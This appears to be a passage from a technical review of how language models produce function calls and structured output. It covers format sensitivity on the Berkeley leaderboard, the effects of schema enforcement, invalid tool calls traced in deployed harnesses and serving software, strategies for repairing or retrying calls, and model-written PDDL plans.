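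For tasks with several steps, a program can check only the final state, such as whether a shop's records show one refund of $18.50 for order 70412. If the test harness rejects an invalid call and the model corrects it, the task can still count as solved, whereas a test of single calls would count the invalid call as a failure.

The Berkeley leaderboard is the best-known test of function calling. Gorilla, the UC Berkeley project that runs it, announced the current version, V4, in July 2025. *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, the page for the test software, lists V4's three parts as web search, memory management and format sensitivity, which is how much a model's score depends on the format. *BFCL-v4*, the documentation for the evaluation tool EvalScope, lists 5,106 items in 22 categories. In 1,124 of the items, none of the available functions suits the request. In one, the request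 is for the area of a triangle, but the only function computes body mass index, so the model should make no call.

*Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) describes two modes for running the test. In prompt mode, the function descriptions are part of the prompt, and a program parses the call from the model's plain text. In native mode, the server that runs the model handles both the descriptions and the parsing. The study tested models in both modes where possible and reported the better result, so two scores in the same table can come from different modes.

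### How far Berkeley scores depend on the format

The name of one key can greatly change a score. In *Attributing Structured-Output Gains in Function Calling*, Chen, Chen and Kong (2026) used 300 Berkeley items and a scoring program that accepts `name` as the key for the function's name. A model that chose the right function and arguments but wrote `function_name` got no credit. The researchers then rescored the same outputs, allowing the alternative keys.

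For Qwen3-4B, a prompt that specified the expected keys raised the standard score from 42.0% to 62.3% but lowered the rescored accuracy by 9 points. Rescoring can only add correct calls, so rescored accuracy was at least 62.3% with this prompt and at least 71.3% without it. At least 29% of the calls made without the prompt were therefore right but invalid, with an error only in a key. The prompt fixed the keys but apparently made the choice of functions or arguments worse.

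The effect differed in other models. A short instruction about the format alone raised Qwen3-8B's score from 58.0% to 79.3% but lowered Qwen3-32B's by 8 points. Such instructions also don't transfer to benchmarks that use a different format. The Berkeley-style JSON instruction lowered scores by 19 to 55 points on API-Bank, which requires calls in square brackets.

The format of the tool descriptions can also affect accuracy. In *Notation Matters*, Kutschka and Geiger (2026) rewrote them in TOON, a notation that saves tokens by replacing braces and quotation marks with indentation and tables. Mistral-Small-24B still wrote its calls in JSON, but its accuracy on one group of Berkeley tasks fell from 89% to 53%. Kutschka and Geiger suspect that the model's training data contained little TOON, but unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain why the same change raised its score on another benchmark by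 13 points. When models also had to write their calls in a compact notation, failed parses in multi-step tasks led to extra rounds of reasoning. For models that reasoned at length, these rounds could use more tokens than the notation saved.

Patel and colleagues replaced JSON calls with short Python scripts, which the harness ran. Of the 14 models they tested on 309 Berkeley items, 11 did at least as well with Python as with JSON. The table shows five of the 14 models.

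| Model | JSON calls | Python scripts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.9% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.9% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 73.5% | 84.1% |

The three large losses have the same cause. These models wrote line breaks as a backslash followed by the letter n, so any script longer than one line failed with a syntax error and scored zero, whatever functions and arguments it contained. Patel and colleagues attribute the difference to model generations, but GPT-5.4-mini is newer than GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano, which scored slightly higher with Python than with JSON. The error seems more likely to be a specific pattern learned in training than a general weakness of older models.

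Claude Sonnet 5 began to leave out some JSON calls when a task needed about 70 at once, but its Python scripts still made all 100 calls in the largest test.

*Natural Language Tools* (2025) goes further by letting models choose tools in plain language. Performance rose by 26.1 points for open-weight models and 10.6 for leading closed ones. The method also separates choosing a tool from writing the reply, which may explain some of the gain.

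### Small models with an enforced schema

Ray compared the same tasks with and without enforcement, which none of these earlier experiments did. Three small models (Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and SmolLM2-1.7B) each attempted 1,000 problems in five families: arithmetic, joining the last letters of words, tracking who holds a key, true-or-false logic, and filling in the arguments of a tool call. In one mode, the prompt asked for JSON. In another, the decoder enforced a schema with only an answer field.

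Enforcement raised validity from 61.5% to 100% and lowered the share of right answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. But *executable accuracy*, the share of outputs that were both right and usable by a program, fell only from 12.0% to 11.0%. Splitting the outputs into four groups, by whether they were valid and whether they were right, shows why.

| Outcome | JSON requested | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
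| Valid and right | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Right but invalid | 7.7% | 0% |
| Valid but wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |
| Invalid and wrong | 30.8% | 0% |

When the prompt only asked for JSON, 7.7% of outputs had the right answer in an object that a program would reject. Enforcement could have made all of these usable, but with enforcement the models' share of right answers was 8.7 percentage points lower, which slightly more than cancelled the gain.

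About 31 points of the 39-point rise in valid but wrong outputs come from outputs that were already wrong and became valid. Only the remaining 8.7 points reflect worse content.

Different models also had opposite results, which the averages don't show. Ray reports each model's loss and its score under enforcement, and the other figures can be calculated from these and the averages.

| Model | Right, JSON requested | Valid and right, JSON requested | Valid and right, schema enforced |
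|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.6% | 8.8% | 2.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 31.7% | 24.3% | 11.7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | about 13% | about 3% | 18.7% |

Both Qwen models lost more than half of their usable answers, while SmolLM2 gained about 16 points. Ray records SmolLM2's tax as zero because the paper's definition doesn't allow negative values. Enforcement changed the results of all three models, but a developer who saw only the average would conclude that it makes no difference.

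The task families differ just as much. When the prompt asked for JSON, 32.2% of arithmetic answers were right, but only 3.3% were usable, meaning both right and in a valid object. Enforcement cut the right answers to 5.3%, all of them usable. In the tracking task, 98.7% of outputs were valid without enforcement, so enforcement could make few more answers usable, and accuracy fell from 29.0% to 16.5%. The letter and tool-call families scored close to zero in both modes, so their results can't show whether enforcement helps. In the logic family, usable answers rose from 27.2% to 33.3%. That is still below the 50% expected from a coin toss, so these models were probably failing at something other than logic.

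Much of the accuracy may be lost because the schema lacks room for intermediate steps, not because of masking. A model can still write out some steps when the prompt asks for JSON without enforcing it. Ray tested schemas with more room for these steps in a smaller experiment with four models and 400 outputs per mode.

| Mode | Right | Valid and right |
|---|---|---|
| JSON requested | 31.5% | 24.5% |
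| Answer-only schema enforced | 26.8% | 26.8% |
| Schema with a rationale field enforced | 36.5% | 36.5% |
| Free reasoning first, schema afterwards | 40.7% | 40.7% |

When the output included a field for the model's rationale, enforcement did better than the request alone on both measures. The experiment had only 20 problems per family for each model, so Ray treats it as a guide to design.

Qwen2.5-3B, a somewhat larger model, was no less affected in the main tasks. Its accuracy fell from 39.0% to 23.7% with the answer-only schema. All its correct answers had already been in valid objects, so the schema could not help by making correct answers valid.

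### The calendar test

Ray's best-known result comes from a test closer to a real function call. Qwen2.5-1.5B received 200 requests to schedule a meeting, each with a duration, a person, a topic, a date and a time. It had to return a call to `create_calendar_event` with those details and a title. Both modes required the same object, which had no field for reasoning. Every output was valid, but the content differed greatly between modes.

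| Result | JSON requested | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 183 (91.5%) | 96 (48.0%) |
| Only the duration wrong | 8 | 102 |
| Only the topic wrong | 7 | 0 |
| Several fields wrong | 2 | 2 |

In the call that booked 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting, the date, time, person and topic were all right.

All 400 outputs parsed, so parsing failures can't explain these errors. The errors also don't seem to fit the idea that enforcement damages content by using up ability the model needs for the task, since one would then expect errors in several fields. Apart from the duration, the model got 198 of 200 calls right with enforcement, slightly more than without it. The duration wasn't hard to find either, because the request stated it in minutes.

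A stronger reason to doubt that masking caused the errors is that all 200 outputs from the prompt-only mode already satisfied the schema, so a mask would have had nothing to block. With the same prompt and greedy decoding, a decoder that allows every valid string would have returned the same 200 outputs. With sampling, masking can change accuracy by no more than the probability that an unmasked output is invalid. Since none of the 200 outputs were invalid, that probability is below about 1.5% with 95% confidence, which is far too small to explain the observed loss of 43.5 percentage points.

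So something else probably differed between the two modes, possibly the prompts. Ray's printed template includes the tool's name and an instruction to return JSON, but not field names such as `duration_minutes`. A model is very unlikely to guess all six names correctly 200 times, so the prompt-only requests presumably included a description of the object. If the enforced requests did not, the test partly compared different prompts.

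The decoder may also have been stricter than the schema. Some decoders fix the order of fields or restrict spaces, which can push a small model into text it would rarely write. Or the validity check may have ignored text around the object, such as code fences, that the mask blocked. A software bug is also possible.

Ray tried a second decoding engine, but only on the answer-only schema. The Qwen results held with the second engine, while SmolLM2's accuracy changed. Ray also lists a third mode for the calendar test, "delayed packaging", with the same 91.5% accuracy as the prompt-only mode. This mode adds no evidence, because a program just wrote out the prompt-only outputs again.

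The calendar result is therefore more likely a quirk of one setup than a measure of how much enforcement generally reduces correctness. Repeating the test with a second decoder, a different field order and identical prompts would do much to settle the question. A developer using the same setup would still get the wrong meetings, and a count of valid outputs would not reveal them.

### Calls that the model has to make

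Developers can also require a model to answer with a function call. Strict mode controls the form of a call but doesn't by itself require one. Fan tested GPT-4o-mini on hard mathematics problems using prose, JSON mode and a forced function call.

| Setting | Accuracy | Typical length |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form reasoning | 60% | 752 tokens |
| JSON mode, no schema | 51% | 436 tokens |
| Forced function call | 10% | 328 tokens |

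The drop to 10% is far too large to be chance, unlike the one in JSON mode. Fan attributes the larger drop to the lack of room to reason in a forced call, where in practice the model wrote only the arguments.

This fits the theory that a model needs to write out intermediate steps, but that may not be the whole explanation. A typical forced call was 328 tokens long, far longer than a number, so the model must have written something else in the arguments. GPT-4o-mini also scored about 54% when prompted for JSON with only an answer field, although in that test it could break the format and write out its steps.

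When the model could choose whether to call the function, it did so in only 8 of 100 responses and scored 57%. GPT-4o wrote both text and a call in 70 of 100 responses and also scored 57%, about the same as in prose. Claude Haiku 4.5, whose interface allows text before a call, scored 88% with a call and 87% in prose. Being able to call a function evidently does little harm to a model's score when the model can reason first.

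How much this matters depends on the call. Copying an order number into a field requires no reasoning, so a forced call is probably fine. Calculating a refund for nine unused days of a monthly subscription, less a discount, takes several steps. No forced call can be correct for the Berkeley triangle question.

### When a wrong call passes the check

The harness stops invalid calls but executes any valid call, even a wrong one. The format check can make matters worse if people take a pass as a sign that the call is right. Ray therefore recommends that developers track the share of outputs that are valid but wrong, alongside validity and accuracy.

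Accuracy alone can hide an increase in wrong actions, as Ray's logic problems show. If each answer had triggered an action, a program would have carried out 27 right actions and 6 wrong ones per 100 requests when the prompt only asked for JSON, and rejected the other 67 outputs. With the schema enforced, it would have carried out 33 right actions and 67 wrong ones. Executable accuracy improved by 6 points, while the number of wrong actions rose about elevenfold. Leaving retries aside, enforcing the schema is worthwhile only if the harm from a wrong action is less than a tenth of the benefit from a right one.

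Enforcing syntax might be worthwhile for a suggested calendar entry that the user confirms, but it almost certainly isn't for a payment or a file deletion. When a model is this unreliable, rejecting malformed calls also blocks some calls whose content is wrong. A developer who enforces syntax for such actions needs to replace that accidental protection with a check on the content, for example by showing the user the amount or the duration before the program acts.

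## Reports of invalid function calls from deployed systems

Programmers who maintain deployed systems have traced invalid calls to causes that controlled tests leave out, such as a long conversation history or a bug in the code that assembles the prompt. The tests hold the conversation, the schema and the serving software fixed, although all three vary in deployment.

### Correct edits with invented fields

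The fault that Ronacher found in July 2026 concerns Pi's tool for editing files. A call to this tool names a file and gives a list of edits, each with the text to replace and its replacement. The schema allows no other fields in an edit. A failing call looks like this, with file contents made up for illustration:

```
{
  "path": "settings.py",
  "edits": [
    {
      "oldText": "timeout = 30",
      "newText": "timeout = 60",
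      "requireUnique": true
    }
  ]
}
```

In one failed call, only the last field was wrong. In others, the model added `matchCase`, `in_file`, `notes`, `cost`, or an empty `oldText2` and `newText2`. The invalid calls that Ronacher inspected still specified the correct edits, because their old and new text were correct to the byte.

Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 produced such calls, but Anthropic's older models did not. The error appeared only in some conversations, after the model had read files, diagnosed a problem and then written a multi-line edit. A fresh request to edit a file never triggered it. Ronacher could reproduce it only with another user's session records. When Opus 4.8 continued that user's session, it failed around 20% of the time. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the history halved the rate, and strict mode eliminated the failures.

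Ronacher doesn't give the number of trials. The strict-mode result would be convincing even with few trials, because at a failure rate of 20%, a run of 20 edits has only about a 1% chance of containing no failures (0.8^20). The halving would need more trials, because with 50 edits in each condition it would mean 10 failures against 5, a difference that chance could easily produce.

The extra fields appear after the closing quotation mark of `newText`, a string that may be several hundred tokens long. At that point the model has to write either a brace, which ends the edit, or a comma, which commits it to another field. Strict mode presumably blocks the comma once both permitted fields are present. The text of the edit is already complete by then, so blocking the comma can hardly damage the content.

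### Why newer models might do worse

Ronacher's main hypothesis is that Anthropic trained the newer models in Claude Code or a similar harness, which would have rewarded slightly malformed calls.

Claude Code contains a lot of code for repairing malformed calls, but this is fairly weak evidence, since any popular harness would need such code whatever caused the errors. The parameters of Claude Code's edit tool are stronger evidence. The tool takes a file path, an old string, a new string and an optional field called `replace_all`, so a model used to it may have learned that an edit can end with one more optional field. Pi's schema has no such field, so the model would have to make up a name each time, which would explain why Ronacher saw so many different names.

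Anthropic did not confirm any of this in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), an interview published later that month. Asked about contact with the people who train the models, Cat Wu said that everyone at Anthropic works quite closely together. That makes the hypothesis more plausible, but Wu did not say which harness the training uses.

The encoding of the call may also contribute. Based on leaked fragments, Ronacher thinks Claude writes a simple text argument verbatim but has to write a list of objects as JSON, escaping every line break and quotation mark in the code. Pi's list of edits would need this escaping, unlike Claude Code's flat arguments. But older Claude models could write the same lists, so the encoding alone doesn't explain why newer ones fail.

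Pi's edit tool had also changed in March 2026 to accept only a list of edits, because models had been mixing up that form with an older one for single edits. The change removed one source of invalid calls but made the tool look less like Claude Code's. Ronacher recalls that Opus 4.5 adapted exceptionally well to unfamiliar edit tools when it came out, but that was before the change, so his comparison is partly between different schemas.

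The session history may also contribute to invalid calls. A model continues from its own text, so one invented field early in a session might encourage more. Removing the failed calls from the history would test this, but removing only the reasoning does not, because the earlier calls remain.

Some apparent declines in a model's abilities come from the software around it. In October 2025, a user reported on the forum of the code editor Cursor, in *Edit tool issues in Cursor CLI*, that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 could no longer edit files reliably and were writing Python scripts to do it instead. The reply blamed recent reliability problems in Cursor's editing tool. Anthropic's account of complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026 discusses a change to the default amount of reasoning. A fault in Pi would probably also have affected older Claude models and OpenAI's Codex models, which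 Ronacher tested without finding this problem.

Outsiders cannot inspect Anthropic's training, but they could easily test part of the hypothesis by giving Pi's tool the field names and layout of Claude Code's, including `replace_all`, and seeing whether the invented fields disappear from the same sessions. If they do, the practical remedy is for a harness to include several edit tools and use the one that suits the model, an option Willison raises as a question. OpenAI, for example, has trained its models to use a different mechanism, `apply_patch`.

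The figures are from July and cover only the models available then. Ronacher did not test Fable, Anthropic's more capable line, because the service might have switched to Opus without notice. Anthropic released Opus 5 later in July, and Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 in September (*Claude Platform release notes*, 2026). Pi's *Changelog* shows that Opus 5.5 has since replaced Opus 4.8 as its default Claude model.

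### One model on different servers

With a closed model such as Claude, outsiders can't easily tell the model's errors from those of the provider's software. This is easier with open-weight models, because different companies can run the same one. Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 models and also sells access to them. Its *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* states that K2's performance was inconsistent across the companies serving it, and offers a function-calling test so that customers can compare providers.

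Moonshot AI later reported in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* that many odd benchmark scores came from wrong sampling settings, and that even apart from these, differences between its own service and others were widespread. Moonshot competes with the companies it tests, but an independent investigation traced the differences on one system to specific faults, which Moonshot's engineers then helped to fix.

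That system was vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer ran Moonshot's 4,000-request test on the program.

| | Moonshot's service | vLLM before the fixes | vLLM after the fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls attempted | 1,286 | 248 | 1,325 |
| Failed the check | 0 | 30 | 318 |
| Passed the check | 1,286 | 218 | 1,007 |

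Before the fixes, most of the missing calls were ones the model never attempted, rather than invalid ones. It attempted about a thousand fewer calls than on Moonshot's service, and only 30 of the calls it did attempt failed the check.

The main cause was a missing marker, which should end each Kimi prompt and open the model's turn. A function supplied with the model adds this marker if the serving software passes it a certain setting. For security reasons, vLLM passed only settings that the function declared by name. Kimi's function accepted this setting through a catch-all parameter, so vLLM silently dropped it. The prompt therefore ended after the user's message, and the model often continued in plain text instead of making a call. The engineer found the fault by building the prompt separately and sending it directly to the model, which fixed most of the failures.

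Another fault garbled the conversation history. The message accompanying an earlier function call was sometimes empty. vLLM turned the empty text into a list containing an empty item, and Kimi's template then printed the list, including its brackets, into the prompt.

The remaining fault was in how vLLM parsed the output. Kimi gives each call an identifier such as `functions.search:2`, and vLLM took the function's name from the part after the full stop. Some conversations contained identifiers from other systems, such as `search:0`, and the model sometimes imitated them and wrote `search:2`. Without a full stop in the identifier, vLLM's parser discarded the entire call, even when the rest of it was valid. Moonshot's own service avoids this by rewriting old identifiers before the model receives them.

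None of these faults shows that the model prioritizes content over format. Two of them damaged the prompt. In the identifier fault, the model copied a format from its context, and a slightly more tolerant parser could have accepted the call. A developer diagnosing an invalid call should therefore start with the model's exact input and output text. For the hardest cases, vLLM recommends checking the individual tokens.

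After the fixes, the model attempted about as many calls as on Moonshot's service, but 24% of them failed the check, compared with 12% before. (The article's text gives 971 valid calls and 316 errors, slightly different from its table.) In some of the failed calls, the model called a tool that had appeared earlier in the conversation but was not available in the current request, such as an image generator. Moonshot's service prevents this with its Enforcer component, which uses constrained decoding to allow only the tools in the request. vLLM had no equivalent at the time.

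The zero in Moonshot's column therefore depends on both the weights and the Enforcer, and a company that runs the same weights without constrained decoding shouldn't expect to match it. The zero also doesn't measure whether the content of the calls is appropriate. If a user asks for a picture and the request offers only a search tool, blocking a call to an image generator could lead the model to make a valid but useless search.

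### Repairing a call or asking again

A harness that receives an invalid call can repair it or return an error and let the model try again. Claude Code repairs many kinds of errors. It drops unknown fields, accepts `old_str` for `old_string` and `path` for `file_path`, converts values to the right type, and fixes broken codes for special characters.

Pi is stricter about unknown fields, but it also repairs some calls. When a user resumes an old session, Pi silently converts edits from the earlier form into the current list. Since version 1.5.0, for tools defined in plain JSON Schema, it has also converted numeric strings to numbers and wrapped single values in a list where needed. With this conversion, the refund call that gave the amount as `"18.50"` would go through.

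Such repairs are safe when the call has only one plausible meaning. Dropping a field is riskier because the field may have mattered, in which case the repair turns an invalid call into a valid but wrong one. If a tool changes the first match it finds, and the harness drops a `requireUnique` field that the model added, the edit may change the wrong match, which the field was meant to prevent. The extra `oldText2` and `newText2` in Ronacher's example were empty. If they had contained a second edit, a harness that dropped them would have made only the first edit and reported success. Similarly, if a call to refund 18.50 includes an extra `currency` field set to Canadian dollars, a harness that drops the field refunds 18.50 US dollars instead.

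Some repairs also change the content. According to *Why Claude Code's Edit Tool Doesn't Mangle Your Files*, when Claude Code can't find the text to replace, it searches again, treating curly and straight quotation marks as the same. It then converts the quotation marks in the replacement to match the file's. This is usually what the user wants, but it could break program code inserted into a passage with curly quotation marks, because code needs straight ones.

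Returning an error avoids the guess but takes another turn. If each attempt at an edit has an independent 20% chance of failing, a successful edit takes 1.25 attempts on average, and the model has to write the whole replacement text again each time. A good error message makes the next attempt more likely to succeed. Pi's messages used to contain phrases such as "must have required properties path" and now have the form "path: missing" or "limit: expected number, got string". If a script asks for a tool called `Bash`, the message includes `bash` as a suggestion. A plain retry lacks this information, and in Vasileva's tests models that simply tried again tended to fail the same prompts. A harness can also combine the methods by repairing the call, running it, and mentioning the correction in the result.

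Asking a model to find its own mistakes is less reliable. *Inference-Time Feedback for Reasoning Controllability in Diffusion Language Models* (Barbour and Zhan, 2026) tested this by giving small models 50 scientific planning tasks. Each answer needed five headings in order, two to four bullet points under most of them, no repetition and a closing marker. The model wrote a draft, criticised it in three points and revised it. Some of the models were *diffusion models*, which fill in and refine many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. The table shows how many answers met each rule before and after revision.

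| Model | All headings | Right number of bullets | No repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 32% → 38% | 8% → 26% | 74% → 76% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56% → 28% | 50% → 26% | 98% → 98% |
| WeDLM-8B (diffusion) | 66% → 76% | 58% → 58% | 98% → 98% |

Qwen3-8B included all five headings in 28 of its 50 drafts but only 14 of its revisions. The smallest model in the table improved on every rule, while WeDLM-8B improved only on headings.

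Barbour and Zhan conclude that revision substantially improves local details, above all the closing marker, which every revised answer had. But their software added the marker whenever the model left it out, so the marker score was guaranteed to be 100%. The combined score for bullets and repetition, which excludes the marker, rose only for Qwen3-0.6B. It stayed the same for WeDLM-8B and fell for Qwen3-8B and two smaller diffusion models.

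Unlike an ordinary retry, the procedure revised every answer, including those that already followed the rules. The model wrote the criticism itself and also had to comment on plausibility and length. No program identified which rule it had broken. Answers were limited to 256 tokens, so some revisions may also have been cut off before the last heading. The results are therefore not evidence against sending back a specific error message after a failed check. They do support Barbour and Zhan's own recommendation to run such a loop only when a quick check has found a fault.

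### Practical limits of strict mode

Strict mode stopped the invented fields in Ronacher's runs, but Claude Code does not use it. Ronacher presumes this is because requests to Anthropic fail if their strict tool definitions are too complex. Anthropic's limit of 20 strict tools per request could also be a problem for a coding harness, because users often connect extra tools.

In August 2026, Pi added strict mode for its four default tools, which read, write and edit files and run commands, but only for users who turn on experimental features. Support for strict mode varies by model, so a harness has to track what each model supports. A later version of Pi, for example, lets developers mark certain Gemini models as able to use strict tools when the model's name doesn't include its version.

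Several newer Claude models, including Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, reject requests that force a tool call. Anthropic advises developers to let Opus 5.5 decide whether to call a tool and to use strict mode for the arguments. The change may prevent some wrong calls, since GPT-4o-mini did very badly in Fan's test of forced calls, but programs that relied on getting a call every time now have to handle replies in prose.

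Developers sometimes write the first characters of the model's answer themselves, such as an opening brace, so that it cannot begin with a polite sentence. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted such requests, but Haiku 5.5 can reject them.

### Failure rates without a denominator

Ronacher's 20% comes from a session that somebody chose because it failed. If one session in a hundred behaves like this and the others never fail, the failure rate over all edits is 0.2%, assuming sessions are equally long; if one in five does, the rate is 4%. Finding the true rate would require logging every edit call, with its model and outcome, across a representative set of sessions.

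Moonshot's test does have a known denominator, and its results show how misleading a bare count of errors can be. On vLLM, invalid calls rose from 30 to 318 after the fixes, but valid calls rose from 218 to 1,007 over the same 4,000 requests. A user who saw only the error log would have thought the fixes had made things much worse.

Error logs also record invalid calls more reliably than valid but wrong ones. With an edit tool, the harness catches a wrong `oldText` because it can't find that text in the file, but it writes a wrong `newText` straight into the program. Bug reports will therefore overrepresent calls that are right but invalid relative to those that are valid but wrong. The correct text in Ronacher's failed edits doesn't show that the model keeps content correct at the expense of format, since we would also need to know how often the edits that passed the check were wrong.

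Silent repairs distort the record further, so developers who want comparable figures need to log each call before any repair.

Reports of this kind are more useful for finding causes, because a programmer can change one thing and rerun the same session. Ronacher did this by turning on strict mode and the vLLM engineer by building the prompt separately, and neither needed to know how common the fault was.

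## Studies of machine-written plans

Each step of a plan must fit the situation produced by the earlier steps. For example, a household robot cannot take milk from a fridge it has not opened. A plan is malformed if it does not parse, if it names an action or object that does not exist, or if one of its actions breaks a *precondition*, a fact that must hold before the action can happen. A grammar that lists the permitted names can rule out the first two faults, but finding a broken precondition requires a program that tracks the state of the world.

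A plan with none of these faults is *executable*, and it is correct if it also achieves the goal. *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal, 2025) describes a plan for rearranging blocks that starts by lifting block a off block c. The action and both blocks exist, but a is not on c, so the plan fails at its first action. In the paper's tests, only the first 2.65 actions of a model's plan were executable on average, while a conventional planning program's solutions averaged 8.4 actions.

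The failed blocks plan is closer to correct than it looks. With the names a and b swapped throughout, it contains all six actions of the right solution in the right order, plus two that don't belong. The researchers found the swap by comparing the plan with a known solution, but a harness would have no known solution to compare with. Even using known solutions, their repairs raised the success rate only from 21.9% to 27.5%.

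### PDDL and its errors

The standard language for planning problems is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A PDDL problem consists of two files. The *domain file* defines the actions, with their preconditions and effects, and the *predicates*, which are statements that can be true or false, such as "blue is on red". The *problem file* lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. A search program called a *planner* reads both files and looks for a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to the goal.

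The definition below describes lifting one block off another. It contains two errors that Huang and Zhang found in files written by language models (*On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers*, 2024).

```
(:action unstack
  :parameters (?top ?bottom)
  :preconditions (and (on ?top ?bottom) (clear ?top) (arm-empty))
  :effect (and (holding ?top) (not (on ?top ?bottom))
               (not (clear ?top)) (not (arm-empty))))
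```

The syntax error is the keyword `:preconditions`, which should be `:precondition`. The semantic error is that the effect `(clear ?bottom)` is missing. This effect means that nothing is on the lower block any more.

Once the keyword is corrected, the file parses, and how much the missing effect matters depends on the problem. If a blue block is on a red one and the goal is to reverse their order, the red block never becomes clear, so the planner finds no solution. If the goal is only to put the blue block on the table, the planner still finds the right plan.

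Other semantic errors produce a wrong plan. If the action for picking up a block from the table did not require the block to be clear, the planner would pull the red block out from under the blue one and put it on top. *PDDLCoder* (2026) treats syntax errors, problems without a solution, and solutions that conflict with the task as separate failures that need different tools. The user receives a valid but wrong plan only in the last case. Researchers can detect such a plan with VAL, a program that runs a plan step by step against correct PDDL files, but a user who had a model write the files has no correct version to check against.

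### Executability against correctness

Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) gave an early account of a trade-off between semantic correctness and syntactic compliance in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*. They asked language models to plan 88 household tasks in VirtualHome, a simulated home. VirtualHome accepts 47,522 steps, each combining one of 42 actions with objects in the home. The simulator determined whether each plan could run, and ten people judged whether it would complete the task.

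The simulator could not run most plans written in free text. A step such as "microwave the chocolate milk" makes sense to a person but matches none of the permitted steps. The researchers therefore used a second, smaller model to find the permitted step closest in meaning to each proposed one. They added that permitted step to the plan before asking the planning model for the next, so that the model continued from steps the simulator could run. They also replaced the fixed example in the prompt with the plan for the most similar known task.

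| Plans | Executable | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B, free text | 7.8% | 77.9% |
| GPT-3 175B, mapped to permitted steps | 73.1% | 66.1% |
| Codex 12B, free text | 18.1% | 64.9% |
| Codex 12B, mapped to permitted steps | 78.6% | 54.9% |
| Written by people in VirtualHome's format | 100% | 70.1% |

Executability rose by 60 points or more, but correctness fell by 10 to 12 points. Some of this drop came from the mapping, which handled compound steps badly, such as brushing teeth with both a toothbrush and toothpaste. Other plans ended too early, partly because VirtualHome lacks actions that some tasks need. People who wrote plans under the same restrictions also scored only 70% for correctness, so the simulator's limited vocabulary may explain much of the drop.

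The fall in correctness after mapping is also uncertain. The standard errors of the four correctness scores range from 5 to 8 points. If the ratings before and after mapping are independent, each fall is only slightly larger than the standard error of the difference.

Even if the fall in correctness is real, the mapped plans were far more useful. Only 7.8% of GPT-3's free-text plans were executable, so at most 7.8% were both executable and correct. After mapping, 73.1% were executable and 66.1% were correct, so at least 39% must have been both (73.1 + 66.1 − 100).

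One comparison in the same study shows no trade-off between executability and correctness. Fine-tuning a smaller, 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 model on human-written plans raised executability from 26% to 66% and correctness from 49% to 65%. However, executability alone is a poor measure of quality. GPT-2, a much weaker model, wrote executable plans 39% of the time, mostly by ignoring the task and repeating the example from the prompt.

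### Syntax and semantic errors by model

Huang and Zhang used a conventional planner to find the plans, so the models only had to translate each description into a PDDL domain file and problem file. A translation was *solvable* if the planner found a plan, and *correct* if VAL accepted that plan under the true files. The table shows the results out of 100 problems with naturally worded descriptions. The logistics problems involve moving packages by truck and aeroplane.

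| Model | Blocks: solvable | Blocks: correct | Logistics: solvable | Logistics: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 19 | 3 | 13 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 64 | 60 | 20 | 2 |
| o3-mini | 79 | 68 | 43 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83 | 81 | 51 | 9 |

The stronger models' solutions to blocks problems were usually correct, but in logistics, 42 of the 51 plans from DeepSeek-R1's files were wrong. When the descriptions stated every precondition and effect, all 64 of its solvable logistics files produced correct plans. The model could evidently write the planning language but had trouble supplying facts that a natural description leaves out.

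Huang and Zhang then examined 20 failures for each of six models. The columns for the domain and problem files show the number of semantic errors, and one failure can contain several kinds of error.

| Model | Blocks: syntax | Blocks: domain | Blocks: problem | Logistics: syntax | Logistics: domain | Logistics: problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 15 | 20 | 20 | 7 | 20 | 15 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 3 | 20 | 14 | 8 | 20 | 20 |
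| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 | 20 | 18 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 20 | 20 | 17 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 | 20 | 19 | 2 | 20 | 19 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 2 | 18 | 5 | 20 | 19 |

These counts cover only failed outputs. GPT-4o failed on 40 of the 100 blocks problems, and a tenth of the sampled failures had a syntax error, so roughly 4% of all its outputs had one. Llama-3.1-70B failed on every problem, and probably close to 100% of its outputs had a syntax error.

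Every Llama file in the sample had a semantic error in the domain file as well as formatting errors. In one file from the 8B model, picking up a block takes it off the table and puts it back on the table in the same step. The file also has no way to state that the arm is holding a block. Correcting the keywords would have made the file readable to the planner, but the world it described would still have been impossible.

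Having a model write PDDL often worked better than asking it for the plan directly, but not always. GPT-4o solved 60 blocks problems through PDDL and 33 directly, while o3-mini solved 68 through PDDL and 87 directly. Newer models have done better at both. *Integrating the Unified Planning Framework via MCP with Large Language Models*, a 2026 workshop paper by Saraiva and Kirste, cites a study in which Gemini 3 Flash wrote correct problem files for all 200 blocks problems. It also cites a study in which GPT-5, planning directly, solved 94% of blocks problems but only 41% of problems about planetary rovers.

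### What a syntax checker can repair

The most striking figures on files that parse but have the wrong meaning come from Planetarium, an earlier benchmark. Saraiva and Kirste report that 96.1% of GPT-4o's problem files on Planetarium were parseable and 24.8% were correct. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, gives a range of 24.8% to 34.2% for correct results on the benchmark.

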